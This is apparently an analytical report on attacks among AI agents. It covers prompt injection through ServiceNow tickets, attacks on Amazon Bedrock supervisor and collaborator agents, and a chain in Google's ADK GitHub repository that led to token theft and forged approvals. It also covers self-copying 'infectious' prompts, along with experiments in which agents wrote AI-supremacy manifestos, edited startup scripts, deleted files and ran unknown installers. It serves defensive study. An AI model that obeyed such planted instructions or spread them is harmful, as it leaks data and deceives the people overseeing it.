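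He used two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents, in a channel that only an administrator could access. One read and categorised support tickets. The other could read, create and update records. The attacker was an ordinary user who could create tickets but could not read other people's. The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker creates a ticket with instructions in its description field. They direct any agent reading it to copy the text of another, confidential ticket into this one, to find other agents if it needs help, and then to continue with its original task.
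2. The administrator has the categorising agent process the ticket.
3. The agent reads the instructions and enlists the record-management agent, which can fetch the confidential text and write it into the attacker's ticket.
4. The attacker opens their own ticket and reads the text.

The action used the administrator's privileges because Now Assist agents, unless a company configures them otherwise, run with the rights of the user who started the interaction, regardless of who wrote the text they read. ServiceNow's access rules would have stopped the attacker from opening the confidential ticket, but the request came from an agent working for an administrator. Neither agent was malicious, and the second one added more powerful tools. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* is therefore misleading when it describes malicious, low-privileged agents recruiting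 higher-privileged ones. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email records out of the system.

The administrator probably received the categorisation they asked for, since the planted text let the agent finish its task. The text copied from another ticket also replaced the planted instructions in the description field, so someone who opened the ticket afterwards would see no sign of an attack unless they could look up an earlier version.

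ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. When Costello contacted the company, its security staff confirmed that the behaviour was intended, and the company updated its documentation. Costello also sees it as a configuration problem. He told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI".

An administrator's agent needs the administrator's rights to be of much use, and letting agents find their own helpers saves developers some work. Together, these features let a user with almost no rights direct an administrator's agents, although the administrator had agreed only to have a ticket categorised.

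AppOmni says these attacks work only when the agents' tools run without supervision, so the discovery settings alone would not have made this one possible. It recommends supervised mode for tools that change records or send emails, so that the user reviews each action before it runs. It also recommends splitting agents into small teams, so that an agent that reads tickets can't invoke one that edits records. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted at MIT, notes that ServiceNow's customers can restrict who may discover or invoke an agent. That restriction would not have stopped this attack, because the administrator was allowed to use both agents.

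The index classes AppOmni's report as risk research, not an incident, and AppOmni does not claim that anybody has used the attack against a real company. AppOmni also had a commercial interest in the subject, since on 19 November 2025 it announced AgentGuard, a product that monitors Now Assist agents for such behaviour.

### Passing orders through a supervisor in Amazon Bedrock

A developer can avoid open-ended discovery by fixing the team of agents in advance. In Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building and running agents, the developer chooses a supervisor and its collaborators, and the supervisor's instructions list the collaborators. Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* tested whether a user of the finished chatbot could still get instructions to a particular collaborator.

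The attacker here is the user, so the company that runs the application is the one unaware of the attack. The text reaches the first agent as direct prompt injection, and a collaborator agent then receives it as a task from its supervisor.

Bedrock offers two ways to organise the team. In supervisor mode, the supervisor breaks each request into parts, delegates them and combines the results. In supervisor with routing mode, a small router examines each request first, sending simple ones to a collaborator that answers the user directly and complex ones to the supervisor. The supervisor doesn't receive the simple requests, so it can't check them.

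Unit 42 used a sample application from Amazon for managing energy use. A supervisor worked with three collaborators, which forecast consumption, gave advice on solar panels and reduced peak loads. The attack proceeded in stages:

- Unit 42 first worked out which mode was in use. Bedrock's default instructions for the router differ from those for the supervisor, and a request that tested for the difference produced a different answer in each mode.
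- It then asked for a thorough account of what the collaborating agents could do. No single collaborator could answer this, so the request reached the supervisor in both modes. The supervisor's instructions forbade it to reveal the agents' names, but it described their functions in enough detail to tell them apart.
- To reach a chosen collaborator in supervisor mode, Unit 42 told the supervisor to forward a message without changing or summarising it. In routing mode, it made the request look like part of the collaborator's speciality.

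Through these channels, the solar agent disclosed a paraphrase of its instructions, and the peak-load agent described its tools and their inputs and outputs. Unit 42 also got the solar agent to create a support ticket for a refund and free credits, although the ticket tool was meant only for solar problems that the agent couldn't solve. The log shows that the tool received the attacker's exact text. Unit 42 describes the ticket as issuing the refund, but in a real company a person or another program might still have to process it.

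Qiao and colleagues found in a much smaller test that a polite assurance can work where a blunt order fails. Their root agent delegated to a file-reading agent, which had instructions to avoid sensitive files. A plain request for a settings file that often contains passwords succeeded in two of five attempts, and the same request with an assurance that the file was safe succeeded in all five. An order to make the file agent ignore its instructions failed all five times, though it concerned a different, more obviously sensitive file. The model was a small Llama 3, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

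Unit 42 had switched off two of Bedrock's protections for its tests. One is a pre-processing prompt, which has a model classify and check the user's input before any agent acts on it. The other is Bedrock Guardrails, which filters inputs and outputs and includes a setting for prompt attacks. With that setting on, Guardrails stopped all the attacks. Unit 42 and Amazon's security team also confirmed that the pre-processing prompt blocks them when properly configured. Unit 42 found no vulnerability in Bedrock.

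This is a better result than ServiceNow's protection achieved, but the attacks were quite different. Unit 42's instructions came through the chat window, where a filter can inspect them before any agent reads them, while Costello's were in a ticket that an agent opened during a task. Unit 42 also doesn't report rewording its attacks to get past the Guardrail, as a determined attacker would. The result still gives developers a good reason to turn the protections on.

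## A public triage agent that could start a maintainers' agent: Google's ADK repository

ServiceNow's agents found each other through a component designed for that purpose. The two agents in a case that Pillar Security published on 3 August 2026 had no such component, but one posted comments on a public website and the other started work whenever a certain kind of comment appeared there. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) explains how an outsider's text could lead the first agent to write the comment that started the second, which had greater powers.

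The website was GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code. Both agents worked in google/adk-python, the repository (shared project folder) for the Python version of ADK, the toolkit Unit 42 used for its demonstrations. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue there to report a problem, or a pull request to propose a code change. A proposed change takes effect only when a maintainer, one of the people who run the project, merges it. Many teams build agents with ADK, so malicious code that got into a release could have spread to their systems too.

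### An agent with a collaborator's account

The first agent triaged, or sorted, incoming contributions. When someone opened a pull request, the agent read it and compared it with the project's contribution guidelines. Its three tools let it fetch a pull request's details, add a label and post a comment. Anyone could trigger it, which made sense because strangers' contributions most need sorting.

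The second agent was Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. It started when a comment on a pull request began with its trigger word, and it took the rest of the comment as its prompt. A variant of the command had it review the proposed code. Google let only the project's owners, members and collaborators start it. A collaborator is an account that a repository's owner has given rights in that repository.

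GitHub offers separate identities for bots and apps, but Google's team had created an ordinary user account called adk-bot and made it a collaborator. The triage agent posted through this account with a personal access token, a long-lived key that lets a program act as the account. Lisichkin saw this on the live site, where GitHub showed "Collaborator" beside the agent's comments. He then wondered whether he could get the triage agent to write the comment that started Gemini CLI.

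### What the permission check tested

GitHub attaches a field called `author_association` to every comment, recording how its author relates to the repository. The workflow for Gemini CLI (an automated job that GitHub runs when some event occurs) read this field, as shown by the code that DevVaibhav07 (2026) quotes in *security*, a pull request to the same repository. The workflow went ahead if the value was owner, member or collaborator. A commenter can't forge the field because GitHub fills it in. GitHub correctly filled in "collaborator" for a comment from adk-bot.

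The check therefore established which account had posted the comment, but Google needed to know whether a trusted person wanted Gemini CLI to run. Barring a stolen password, the account is a good guide to this as long as only people post from trusted accounts, but not once an agent that reads strangers' text also posts from one.

The check would have rejected the trigger comment if an outsider had posted it directly, but it accepted the same words when the outsider put them in a pull request and the triage agent copied them into a comment, because the agent's account was a collaborator. An injected instruction gains authority in much the same way when an orchestrator copies it into a subagent's task.

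Because the triage agent posted with adk-bot's personal token, its comments counted as a user's comments and could start a workflow as well as pass the check. Lisichkin notes that the temporary tokens GitHub issued to the Gemini CLI jobs were too weak to trigger other actions.

### A trial in the researcher's own copy

Lisichkin tested the hand-off in his own project, not on Google's repository. He reproduced the setup there and used one of his accounts in place of adk-bot. The triage model at first ignored the text he planted, apparently because its instructions were to apply the contribution guidelines. He then wrote a pull request that satisfied the guidelines and presented the trigger comment as an ordinary step in triage. The model posted the comment, and Gemini CLI started and listed its tools, as the comment instructed.

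The list included a tool for running shell commands, which can do almost anything on the machine where the job runs. The settings did not restrict Gemini CLI's built-in tools, though Lisichkin had believed that the CLI could use only a fixed set of GitHub functions. An attacker who could run shell commands could read the job's temporary token and use it directly, including for operations the GitHub functions didn't offer.

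### An approval trail for malicious code

The temporary token could not change code, but it could write to issues and pull requests. Lisichkin thought this permission was weak until he read another researcher's warning that it also covers editing and deleting existing issues. An attacker could use the token to rewrite a maintainer's comment, which would still appear under the maintainer's name.

The token could also submit reviews of proposed code and dismiss requests for review. On the live repository, GitHub's automation account had already approved one set of changes after a collaborator asked Gemini CLI for a review, so the project's settings evidently allowed it. Lisichkin combined these abilities into an attack that uses two pull requests:

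1. The attacker first makes some honest contributions to build a reputation, then opens pull request A, which mixes a real fix with malicious code.
2. A collaborator looks at A, comments on it and asks a maintainer to review it.
3. The attacker opens pull request B, whose text contains the injection. The triage agent reads B and posts the comment that starts Gemini CLI, with instructions to act on A.
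4. Gemini CLI's job rewrites the collaborator's comment on A, so that the collaborator appears to be satisfied and to have asked for an automated check.
5. The job then posts an acknowledgement and an approving review from the automation account.
6. It withdraws the request for a human review and replaces the "needs review" label with one that marks A as approved.

Lisichkin staged the result with his own accounts, one acting as the collaborator and another as the maintainer. Someone who viewed pull request A afterwards would read that a collaborator had asked for an automated review and that the review had found no problems. In fact, the collaborator had asked a person to look, and no agent had examined the code.

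The forged request is easier to detect than the approval. GitHub marks edited comments and keeps their earlier versions, so a suspicious maintainer could recover what the collaborator wrote. The approval has no earlier version, because it is a real review event from the real automation account. A maintainer who checked which account submitted it would be wrongly reassured. The workflow's reliance on adk-bot's standing failed in the same way.

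### Google's answer to the first report

Lisichkin reported the attack on 2 June 2026, and Google accepted the report the next day. On 9 July the panel that decides rewards for flaws in Google's open-source software declined to pay. It reasoned that the token let an attacker tamper with a pull request, but a maintainer still had to merge it. It added that Google does not reward software supply-chain attacks that depend on social engineering (deceiving a person). Google still hardened the repository and credited Lisichkin on its Honorable Mentions page.

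Google was right that the agents could not have merged anything themselves. But requiring a maintainer to do the merge is a weaker safeguard when the attack works by misleading that maintainer. A maintainer who read all of the code in pull request A might still catch the malicious part, but one who was busy with many requests and relied on a colleague's comment and an automated review could easily miss it.

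Lisichkin says the project's human safeguards, including required review and protection of the main code branch, kept these flaws from compromising the repository. Google also told him that internal processes would have prevented exploitation unless the attacker used further social engineering.

### The same error in a newer pair of agents

Google had meanwhile added two more workflows, which ran an agent built with its Antigravity library. One analysed new issues and posted its findings as comments. The other wrote code to fix an issue when an owner, member or collaborator posted a command. The analysing agent posted as adk-bot, and the second workflow would accept a command from that account as a collaborator's. An outsider could therefore plant text in an issue to get the analysing agent to post the command.

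Google's *ADK Issue Resolution Orchestrator*, a set of instructions for agents that handle the repository's issues, describes the analysis phase as read-only. The analysis itself may well leave the code unchanged, but in these workflows it ended in a comment, which was enough to start the agent that edits code.

Lisichkin writes that the new workflows appeared over the weekend after his initial discovery. He reported them on Friday 5 June, so he must mean 30 and 31 May, shortly before Google received his first report. Google therefore probably didn't know about the flaw when it repeated the design, which is more forgivable than ignoring a warning. The repetition also suggests that the design comes naturally to competent developers.

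The fixing agent was the more dangerous of the two. Its job held adk-bot's personal token, a Google API key and a key to a Google Cloud account. A filter meant to limit the commands the agent could run rejected characters that can chain commands together and allowed only Git, the standard program for managing versions of code, and GitHub's command-line tool.

However, Git can start other programs, and the filter did not examine the files that the agent wrote, so the agent could write a script and have Git run it. An attacker might not have needed the script, because both permitted programs already had adk-bot's token and could use it to act on GitHub. Lisichkin's video shows an injected issue leading to the theft of that token, which was sent to a server he controlled.

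The Hacker News' *Google Deletes 3 ADK AI Workflows After Malicious GitHub Issue* (2026) reports that little is known about what a thief could have done with the credentials. The workflow declared permission to write to the repository's contents, but that setting applies to GitHub's temporary token, and the job used adk-bot's personal token. The personal token's exact scope is not public, so nobody outside Google can say whether it allowed direct changes to the main branch. Lisichkin makes the same point in the body of his article, although his timeline describes the token as "broadly scoped". The Google Cloud account had access to Vertex AI, Google's platform for AI models, in a project devoted to managing GitHub work. Google did not disclose any wider permissions.

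Google acted quickly on the second report, deleting the two workflows and a third that analysed pull requests in a change with an author date of 9 June. The stated reason was that the workflows handled untrusted content with broad repository credentials. On 16 July Google told Lisichkin that it rated the impact as reduced, because code from GitHub goes through a further internal import and review before it reaches Google's codebase. It confirmed the fix on 21 July. When Lisichkin published, Google had refused a reward for the first report but had not decided on one for the second.

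### What ran on Google's repository

Some parts of both attacks had already occurred on the live site, while others ran only in demonstrations.

| Step | Researcher's demonstrations | Google's live repository |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider's text makes the triage agent post words of the outsider's choosing | Yes | Yes: another researcher had made it post a harmless marker |
| The triage agent's comment starts Gemini CLI | Yes, in Lisichkin's own project | No known case |
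| The automation account approves changes | Yes, as part of the false record | Yes, after a real request from a collaborator |
| The agents' permissions produce a false record of request and approval | Yes, with Lisichkin's own accounts | No known case |
| The fixing agent starts on command and proposes code | Yes | Yes, on a real collaborator's command |
| Injected issue text leads to the theft of adk-bot's token | Yes, on video | No known case |

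Lisichkin says he tried the Gemini CLI hand-off in a lab, but he is less clear about where he recorded the token theft. The Hacker News asked Pillar about the environment and Google for any evidence of exploitation. Neither had replied by publication. The Hacker News found nothing in the disclosure suggesting that real attackers had used the flaw or that anyone had tampered with an ADK release.

*AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python*, an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, classifies the case as an incident rather than a hazard, in text marked as AI-generated, on the ground that the attack paths demonstrate harm. They show only that harm was possible, so "hazard" describes the case better.

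No attack is known, but that is not very reassuring because people were already probing the live agents. Lisichkin gave Google a log of other people's injection attempts across the repository. He does not say whether any of these people had tried to make one agent start another.

### Whether this was the first real-world case

Lisichkin's article calls the finding the first practical, real-world case of agent-to-agent exploitation in a production system. Lisichkin's *I'll just call you*, the abstract of a poster for the security conference DEF CON 34, more modestly describes it as "one of the first documented" agent-to-agent paths towards a potential compromise of the software supply chain.

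Unit 42 showed one agent manipulating another in 2025, but it had built both agents for the purpose. AppOmni's Now Assist attack, from November 2025, is a stronger challenge to Pillar's claim because it used ready-made agents in a commercial product. Pillar can reply that its agents were already running in a public project, but Lisichkin demonstrated the decisive step between them in his own copy of that project. A definition of "real-world" strict enough to exclude AppOmni's work would also put his in doubt.

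Three weeks before Pillar's article, *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that one compromised agent on a Google AI platform could take over every other agent in its project. That attack started with edit permission, so it did not need to persuade an agent with text, as Lisichkin's did. Lisichkin had already reported both of his findings privately to Google when that attack became public.

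There may also be older, unpublished cases. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes flaws in the companies' agents that they paid researchers for reporting. None of the vendors issued a public advisory or assigned a CVE, the standard identifier security teams use to track a known flaw. When reports are handled this quietly, a claim to be first can only mean the first that the claimant knows of. The poster's "one of the first" is well supported, unlike the article's stronger wording.

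### Comments that everyone could read

The message that one agent would have used to start another on GitHub was a public comment, whereas the user in Maria's booking never saw the hotel agent's reply. Anyone could also have seen the conditions for the attack beforehand. On 26 May, a week before Lisichkin's first report, adk-bot labelled a pull request by qizwiz (2026) and commented on it, with the collaborator badge beside its name. The comment was headed "Response from ADK Triaging Agent", so a human reader could tell that an agent had written it, but the permission check was based only on the account.

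DevVaibhav07 also raised a related problem publicly, in a pull request on 5 June. The contributor warned that anyone could trigger three of the repository's agent workflows, which had access to secret credentials, and proposed limiting them to trusted authors. An automated licence checker first asked for a signed licence agreement. The triage agent then thanked the contributor, repeated that request and asked for a testing plan. After the contributor explained again why the change mattered, the agent asked for the testing plan again. A maintainer later asked the contributor to resolve conflicts with newer code. The contributor did so, and on 17 June the maintainer labelled the proposal "needs review".

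The proposal would have kept outsiders from starting the triage agent by opening a pull request, but the agent would have lost its main use. It did not change adk-bot's standing or the scheduled runs of another triage agent, which would presumably still read outsiders' issues. It cited the check that guarded Gemini CLI as a model of a correct one, three days after Lisichkin had privately told Google how to get past that check. A careful reader of the public code could find one weakness and still mistake another flawed check for a sound one.

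Maintainers also cannot rely on reading public comments to stop an attack, because the trigger comment starts the second agent as soon as it is posted. A maintainer who reads the comment an hour later is too late to prevent the run. If the agent has sent a token to an outside server by then, the discussion page may not show it.

The comment also might not look wrong. Real collaborators routinely used the same commands, and adk-bot commented on pull requests all the time. To recognise an attack, a reader would have to know that no maintainer had wanted this run, and then find the planted text that had caused it. Maintainers had delegated triage partly to avoid reading everything, so it would be odd to count on them to study every comment the agent made. In the attack with two pull requests, the attacker could also edit the record they would be studying.

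### Separate accounts and signed actions

Pillar recommends giving each agent its own identity with narrow permissions, and requiring an authorisation signal that untrusted text can't produce. The first measure would have stopped both chains at the permission check. A triage agent with its own account and no collaborator rights could still have commented on pull requests, but its comments would not have started anything. A person's confirmation, given through an account that no agent can use, would meet the second requirement.

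In guidance from 17 August, two weeks after Pillar's disclosure, Google likewise tells developers to assume that an attacker may have manipulated an agent. Its example is a customer support agent that issues refunds. According to Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026), Google recommends a separate service account for each agent and has the agent sign every database change. The database checks the signature before accepting the change.

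Signatures of this kind would help investigators identify which agent had acted and detect later tampering with a signed record. They would not have revealed the outsider behind adk-bot's comment, because the triage agent itself would have written the comment and its signature would have been valid.

Google's design also puts a gateway between the agent and the systems it can affect, with fixed rules such as a limit on the size of a refund. A similar rule for the ADK repository could have blocked any comment by the triage agent that began with a command for another agent. A program can enforce that rule without judging anyone's intent, and the triage agent had no legitimate reason to write such a comment.

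## Instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent

In the attack on Google's repository, an outsider's text had to get through one agent to reach another. An attacker who wants to reach many agents can add an instruction to pass the text on, so that each agent that obeys also infects the next. Programs that spread this way are called worms.

Two experiments, almost two years apart, tested whether ordinary text can spread between language-model agents in the same way. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both now several generations old. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used models released in 2025 and 2026. The *Mind Viruses* team came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme for outside researchers.

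### The four parts of an infectious prompt

Lee and Tiwari built their attack text from four components:

- The hijacking part tells the agent to disregard its original instructions.
- The payload gives each agent a job that suits its role and tools.
- The data part is a shared note. Agents add what they have collected, and it travels with the rest of the text.
- The self-replication part tells the agent to repeat the whole text in its output, where the next agent will read it.

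Suppose a company runs three agents in a row, none of which could steal its customer records alone. The first reads documents from outside, the second can query the customer database, and the third can run code. An attacker can get a document to the first agent but has no direct access to the others. The first agent repeats the attacker's instructions in its message to the second. The second copies customer records into a shared note and repeats the instructions to the third, which sends the note to the attacker's server.

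The last agent in the chain usually writes the answer that the user reads. If it repeated the attack text, the user would see a block of strange instructions in the chat. Lee and Tiwari therefore had the last agent skip the replication step, which would gain the attacker nothing because there is no further agent to infect. If the agent also returns a normal answer to the user's request, the attack succeeds covertly.

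Skipping the last copy hides the attack only from the user. The developer trace would still contain the same text in message after message, so anyone who opens the trace could spot this attack more easily than Unit 42's string of plausible questions.

### Full and partial message sharing

Lee and Tiwari compared two ways for agents to share messages, using 360 pairs of a user's instruction and an attack. With full sharing, every agent reads everything the earlier agents wrote. With partial sharing, an agent reads only what its neighbours pass on. Attacks succeeded about 20% less often with partial sharing.

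Some drop is expected. Under full sharing, the program shows the first infected message to every later agent, even if an agent in the middle fails to copy it. Under partial sharing, each agent along the route has to reproduce the text. As a made-up example, if each agent had a 90% chance of doing so, the text would survive five copies in a row only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

On this evidence, partial sharing only modestly limits the spread of an infection. A developer might choose it because it keeps each agent's context short, and might assume that it will also stop an infection from spreading.

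### Simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents

Lee and Tiwari also released the attack in simulated towns, where between 10 and 50 agents met, talked and remembered their conversations. The number of infected agents rose slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off. This is roughly the logistic curve that epidemiologists use for a disease in a well-mixed population:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N)

Here I is the number of infected agents, N is the size of the town, and β measures how readily an infected agent infects the agents it meets. While I is small, it grows almost exponentially. As I approaches N, most meetings are between two infected agents, so growth stops.

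An agent in such a simulation can't reread everything it has heard, so its program retrieves only some memories, chosen partly by how important the model has rated them. Lee and Tiwari also manipulated this rating so that the attack text would keep returning to the agent's context.

The shape of the curve is less informative than it looks, because anything that passes reliably between agents that mix freely will produce it. In the simulation, the agents copied the text reliably enough to keep it spreading. But a company's agents don't meet at random, and most talk to only a few others, so the text may spread differently among them.

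### Labels on messages from other agents

Lee and Tiwari proposed a defence called LLM Tagging, in which the program puts a label in front of every message from another agent so that the receiving model can tell it from the user's words. The label alone lowered the attack's success rate by only about 5%. When it was combined with an existing safeguard against prompt injection, the success rate fell to 0%, 3% or 16%, depending on the safeguard.

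Labeling a message with its source only helps if the model has a reason to treat that source differently. Orchestrators and subagents routinely exchange legitimate instructions, so a message from another agent is not suspicious in itself.

The later experiments support this reading. Papadopoulos and colleagues' program put the sending agent's name before each message, much as LLM Tagging does, and many of their infections still spread.

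### Copied text and adopted ideas

Papadopoulos and colleagues define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads any agent that adopts it to pass it on. They distinguish this from earlier attacks in which the system's architecture does the copying. For example, a shared memory may store incoming text word for word and then supply it to other agents, so the text spreads whether or not any agent agrees with it.

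An agent that has adopted an idea, rather than copied an instruction, writes to other agents on its own initiative, often in its own words. A developer can stop a shared memory from passing on unchecked text, and a simple filter can find the same paragraph in twenty messages, but neither measure does much against twenty differently worded messages from agents that all favour the same cause. The outcome then depends mostly on how the model responds to them.

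Papadopoulos and colleagues count *Prompt Infection* among the attacks that rely on the architecture. That classification fits full message sharing and the towns' stored memories, but under partial sharing the model itself had to reproduce the text. It did so by following an instruction in the text, and no one had to convince it. This falls somewhere between automatic copying and persuasion.

An influence can also spread without a visible instruction. In *Thought Virus* (2026), researchers biased one agent towards a concept by putting seemingly unrelated tokens in its prompt. The bias weakened as it passed through a network of six agents, but it persisted in both of the layouts they tested. A developer reading the messages would find no instruction in them. The attacker also gains much less from a slight preference for a concept than from a command to send a file.

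### A software team with one infected member

Papadopoulos and colleagues first simulated a software team of six agents, each running for 30 turns. Five took programming tasks from a queue and worked on the same files. They could run commands, send each other private messages and write notes in a memory file. The sixth agent could only send messages, and its system prompt gave it an idea and the drive to spread it.

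The researchers class two of the ideas as benign: concern for whales, and AI welfare (the view that AI systems may deserve moral protection). The harmful ideas were global dominance by a single country (China, the United States or Germany) and the supremacy of AI over humans.

It's hard to guess which wording will spread, so the researchers found it by repeated testing. Kimi K2.5, an open model, rewrote a pool of candidate prompts, the researchers tested how well each one spread, and the best went into the next round. They typically ran nine rounds. The results therefore apply to wording optimised to spread, and an idea that arose by accident would probably spread less well.

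At the end of a run, the program warned each of the five agents that its context was about to be erased and gave it one last turn to write to its memory file. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then scored the file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as infection. For the whale idea, an agent scored 1 if it merely retold a story about whales, and 3 only if it took up the cause independently, for instance by proposing its own conservation project.

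This measure can miss agents that act on an idea without writing it down. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote nothing about AI welfare in its memory files, which the researchers attribute mainly to limited ability. They had also tried judging the whole transcript and questioning the agents afterwards, but found both methods unreliable.

Harmful ideas generally spread less well than benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 took up only the benign ideas, while Gemini 3 Flash took up both kinds. Infection rates were also much lower when the infected agent could message only one agent, which could then message the rest, than when it could message all the others directly. The idea usually failed to spread beyond that one agent, though it succeeded in some trials. The researchers had evolved the prompts in the network with direct messaging, which may explain part of the gap.

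In one team of Gemini agents, the AI supremacy prompt led agents to abandon their tasks, write manifestos into shared files and alter a startup script so that the message would reappear. In one of 20 trials, an agent also sent commands to an internal address of the cloud service hosting the sandbox. More often, agents discussed how to convert or "purge" other agents that had not joined. None of this caused harm outside the simulation.

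The owner of a team like that would probably notice the infection, because they would find tasks unfinished and slogans in the code. The whale idea would also be easy to notice, since it led a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents to write software for translating whale calls. The experiment had no user waiting for a final answer, so it can't show how often such an infection would succeed without the user noticing.

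### A chain of agents that forget everything but their files

In the software team, the infected agent could keep sending messages until the other agents complied. Papadopoulos and colleagues removed this advantage in a second experiment, a chain of brief meetings between two agents. They modelled the agents on OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents.

Each agent had its own sandbox with two files. One, `MEMORY.md`, was empty. The program copied the contents of the other, `SOUL.md`, into the agent's system prompt every time the agent started, and the agent was free to edit it. The chain ran as follows:

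1. The researchers put the attack text in the first agent's `SOUL.md`.
2. This agent met a clean agent. Each had ten turns, and they could exchange messages or ignore each other.
3. A judge read the clean agent's files. If they contained the payload and would probably lead the agent to spread it, the agent counted as infected.
4. The program erased the contexts. The newly infected agent started again with only its files and met another clean agent.

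At each step, the researchers ran several such meetings in parallel and divided them among the agents infected in the previous step. The fraction of clean agents that became infected gives an estimate of p, the probability that one meeting passes on the infection. If each infected agent meets k clean ones, it infects pk of them on average, so the infection grows when k exceeds 1/p.

For the payloads that made agents perform an action, the success rate depended on where an agent had saved the text:

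| Agent passing on the text | Share of infected agents | Infected the next agent | Failed because the first agent didn't try properly | Failed because the next agent resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first agent, infected by the researchers | – | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| A later agent with the text in `SOUL.md` | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| A later agent with the text only in other files | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

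At 55%, an infection would grow if each carrier met two clean agents. At 17%, each carrier would have to meet six.

The self-copying instructions arrive as a message from a stranger, but once an agent saves them in `SOUL.md`, the program presents them at the next start as part of the agent's own system prompt. The agent has no memory of the conversation they came from. When the instructions were in some other file, agents often overlooked or dismissed them after restarting. Developers could block the `SOUL.md` route by preventing agents from editing their own standing instructions or requiring a person to approve each change, but agents like OpenClaw are attractive partly because they can adapt themselves.

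### Ideas that drift and instructions that stay the same

The researchers ran the chain for up to ten hops, and ideas changed as they passed along it. One text began by arguing for American dominance and, many agents later, had become a note about relying on a particular kind of processor and operating system. Each agent had restated the message in its own way and mixed it with its default instructions to be helpful. The texts spread just as well after they lost their political content.

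The remedy that emerged from the breeding process was to have each agent copy at least part of the text exactly. Gemini 3 Flash often agreed to overwrite its `SOUL.md` with the full text. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so less readily and tended to pass on extra files instead. The most durable mind viruses therefore resembled the copied text in *Prompt Infection*, except that an agent first had to accept a reason for copying them.

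Papadopoulos and colleagues also bred four texts containing instructions for the agent to act on. The first had the agent create a file advertising a cryptocurrency, and the second had it secretly change Git commands so that they marked every committed file. The third had it delete files from the user's home folder, and the fourth had it run an installation script from an unknown source. All four texts spread through both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

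Each text presented its action as useful; the one for deleting files described them as rubbish left behind by a previous user. This didn't always work. Some agents examined the installation script before running it, and the researchers failed to breed a text that would make Claude Haiku 4.5 steal secrets and pass the instruction on, though they had some success with Gemini 3 Flash.

In longer runs of 20 hops, all four texts survived, and a few altered versions infected agents more readily than the originals. One successful change credited the text to a named agent and vouched for it. Another added a growing list of agents that had carried it. Nobody designed these changes; they persisted because only the versions that spread stayed in the chain, as in natural selection. The effect appeared in two of the four texts, and the researchers had deleted all other files between meetings to make the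 changes easier to follow. The result is therefore an early sign of what could happen on a larger network.

### How the models differed

The table compares four of the models that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested in both experiments. The results don't line up neatly by capability:

| Model | AI welfare in the software team | AI supremacy in the software team | Action texts in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
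| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Spread | Did not spread | Did not spread |
| GPT-5.4 | Spread | Did not spread | Spread about as well as with Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Spread | Did not spread | Spread |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Spread | Spread | Spread |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the action texts even when the researchers had written them into its `SOUL.md`. It removed them and warned the other agent. It objected to self-copying even when the text was harmless, so attempts to breed a harmless text that it would pass on also failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly, but less so when its `SOUL.md` was empty.

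GPT-5.4 is harder to classify because it rejected AI supremacy, an openly objectionable idea, but accepted actions disguised as maintenance or a shared tradition. A model that rejects harmful opinions may still accept harmful tasks that look routine.

The clearest change since 2024 is that some models now recognise a self-copying instruction and refuse it without a special warning. It is impossible to tell from these two papers how much safer models have become overall, because they have no models in common, used different attack texts, and counted success differently. Measuring that would require running the same attacks on old and new models.

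The most resistant model was made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, and it also served as the judge in the software team. Both facts are reasons for some caution about the result, although the same paper reports that another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was easy to infect with all four action texts.

Agents with an undefined `SOUL.md` were more susceptible than agents with tasks to do. The tasks protected agents mainly by distracting them, as an infected agent would work on its leftover project files instead of passing the text on. A definite personality did not help. An agent instructed to behave like a pirate installed the unknown program and confirmed the installation in pirate speech.

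### A warning in the system prompt

The best defence in the chain was one short paragraph at the end of the clean agent's `SOUL.md`. The researchers warned the agent that other agents might carry self-spreading patterns of thought, and told it to refuse any request that came with an instruction to pass it on. With this paragraph in place, none of the action texts spread. Sometimes the clean agent persuaded the infected one to delete the text from its own `SOUL.md`.

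Papadopoulos and colleagues then tried to evolve texts that would get past the warning, using Claude Haiku 4.5. After 15 rounds and more than 150 candidates, none had spread beyond one hop. In a few cases an agent performed the action but refused to pass the text on, which ended the chain.

A text without a clear instruction to spread stopped spreading after a few meetings between agents, and a text with one matched the description in the warning. An attacker therefore had to choose between a text that spread and one that escaped notice. One text that phrased its instruction to spread as friendly advice between colleagues spread from one agent to the next in about 5% of attempts.

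The result is encouraging, particularly because the researchers used the first version of the paragraph they generated. But they bred texts against the warning on only one model, and they did not include known jailbreaks in the breeding process, which might persuade an agent to ignore its system prompt altogether. They also report no test of whether the warned agents still passed on legitimate requests. An orchestrator may have good reason to ask a subagent to do something and to pass the same request to its own subagents, and an agent that took the warning literally would refuse.

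The warning also covers only attacks that need to spread. Unit 42's research assistant sent the financial assistant a request to buy shares, and the attack did not depend on the financial assistant passing that request on. An agent with this warning in its prompt might still have bought the shares.

### From simulations to deployed products

Neither paper tested a commercial product. The researchers built the teams, the towns and the chains and chose the conditions, several of which favoured the attacker. In the chain, for instance, agents started up with almost nothing to do, the program had already connected them to another agent, and they could talk for ten turns. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge all of this, and add that many real agents can't edit their own system prompt.

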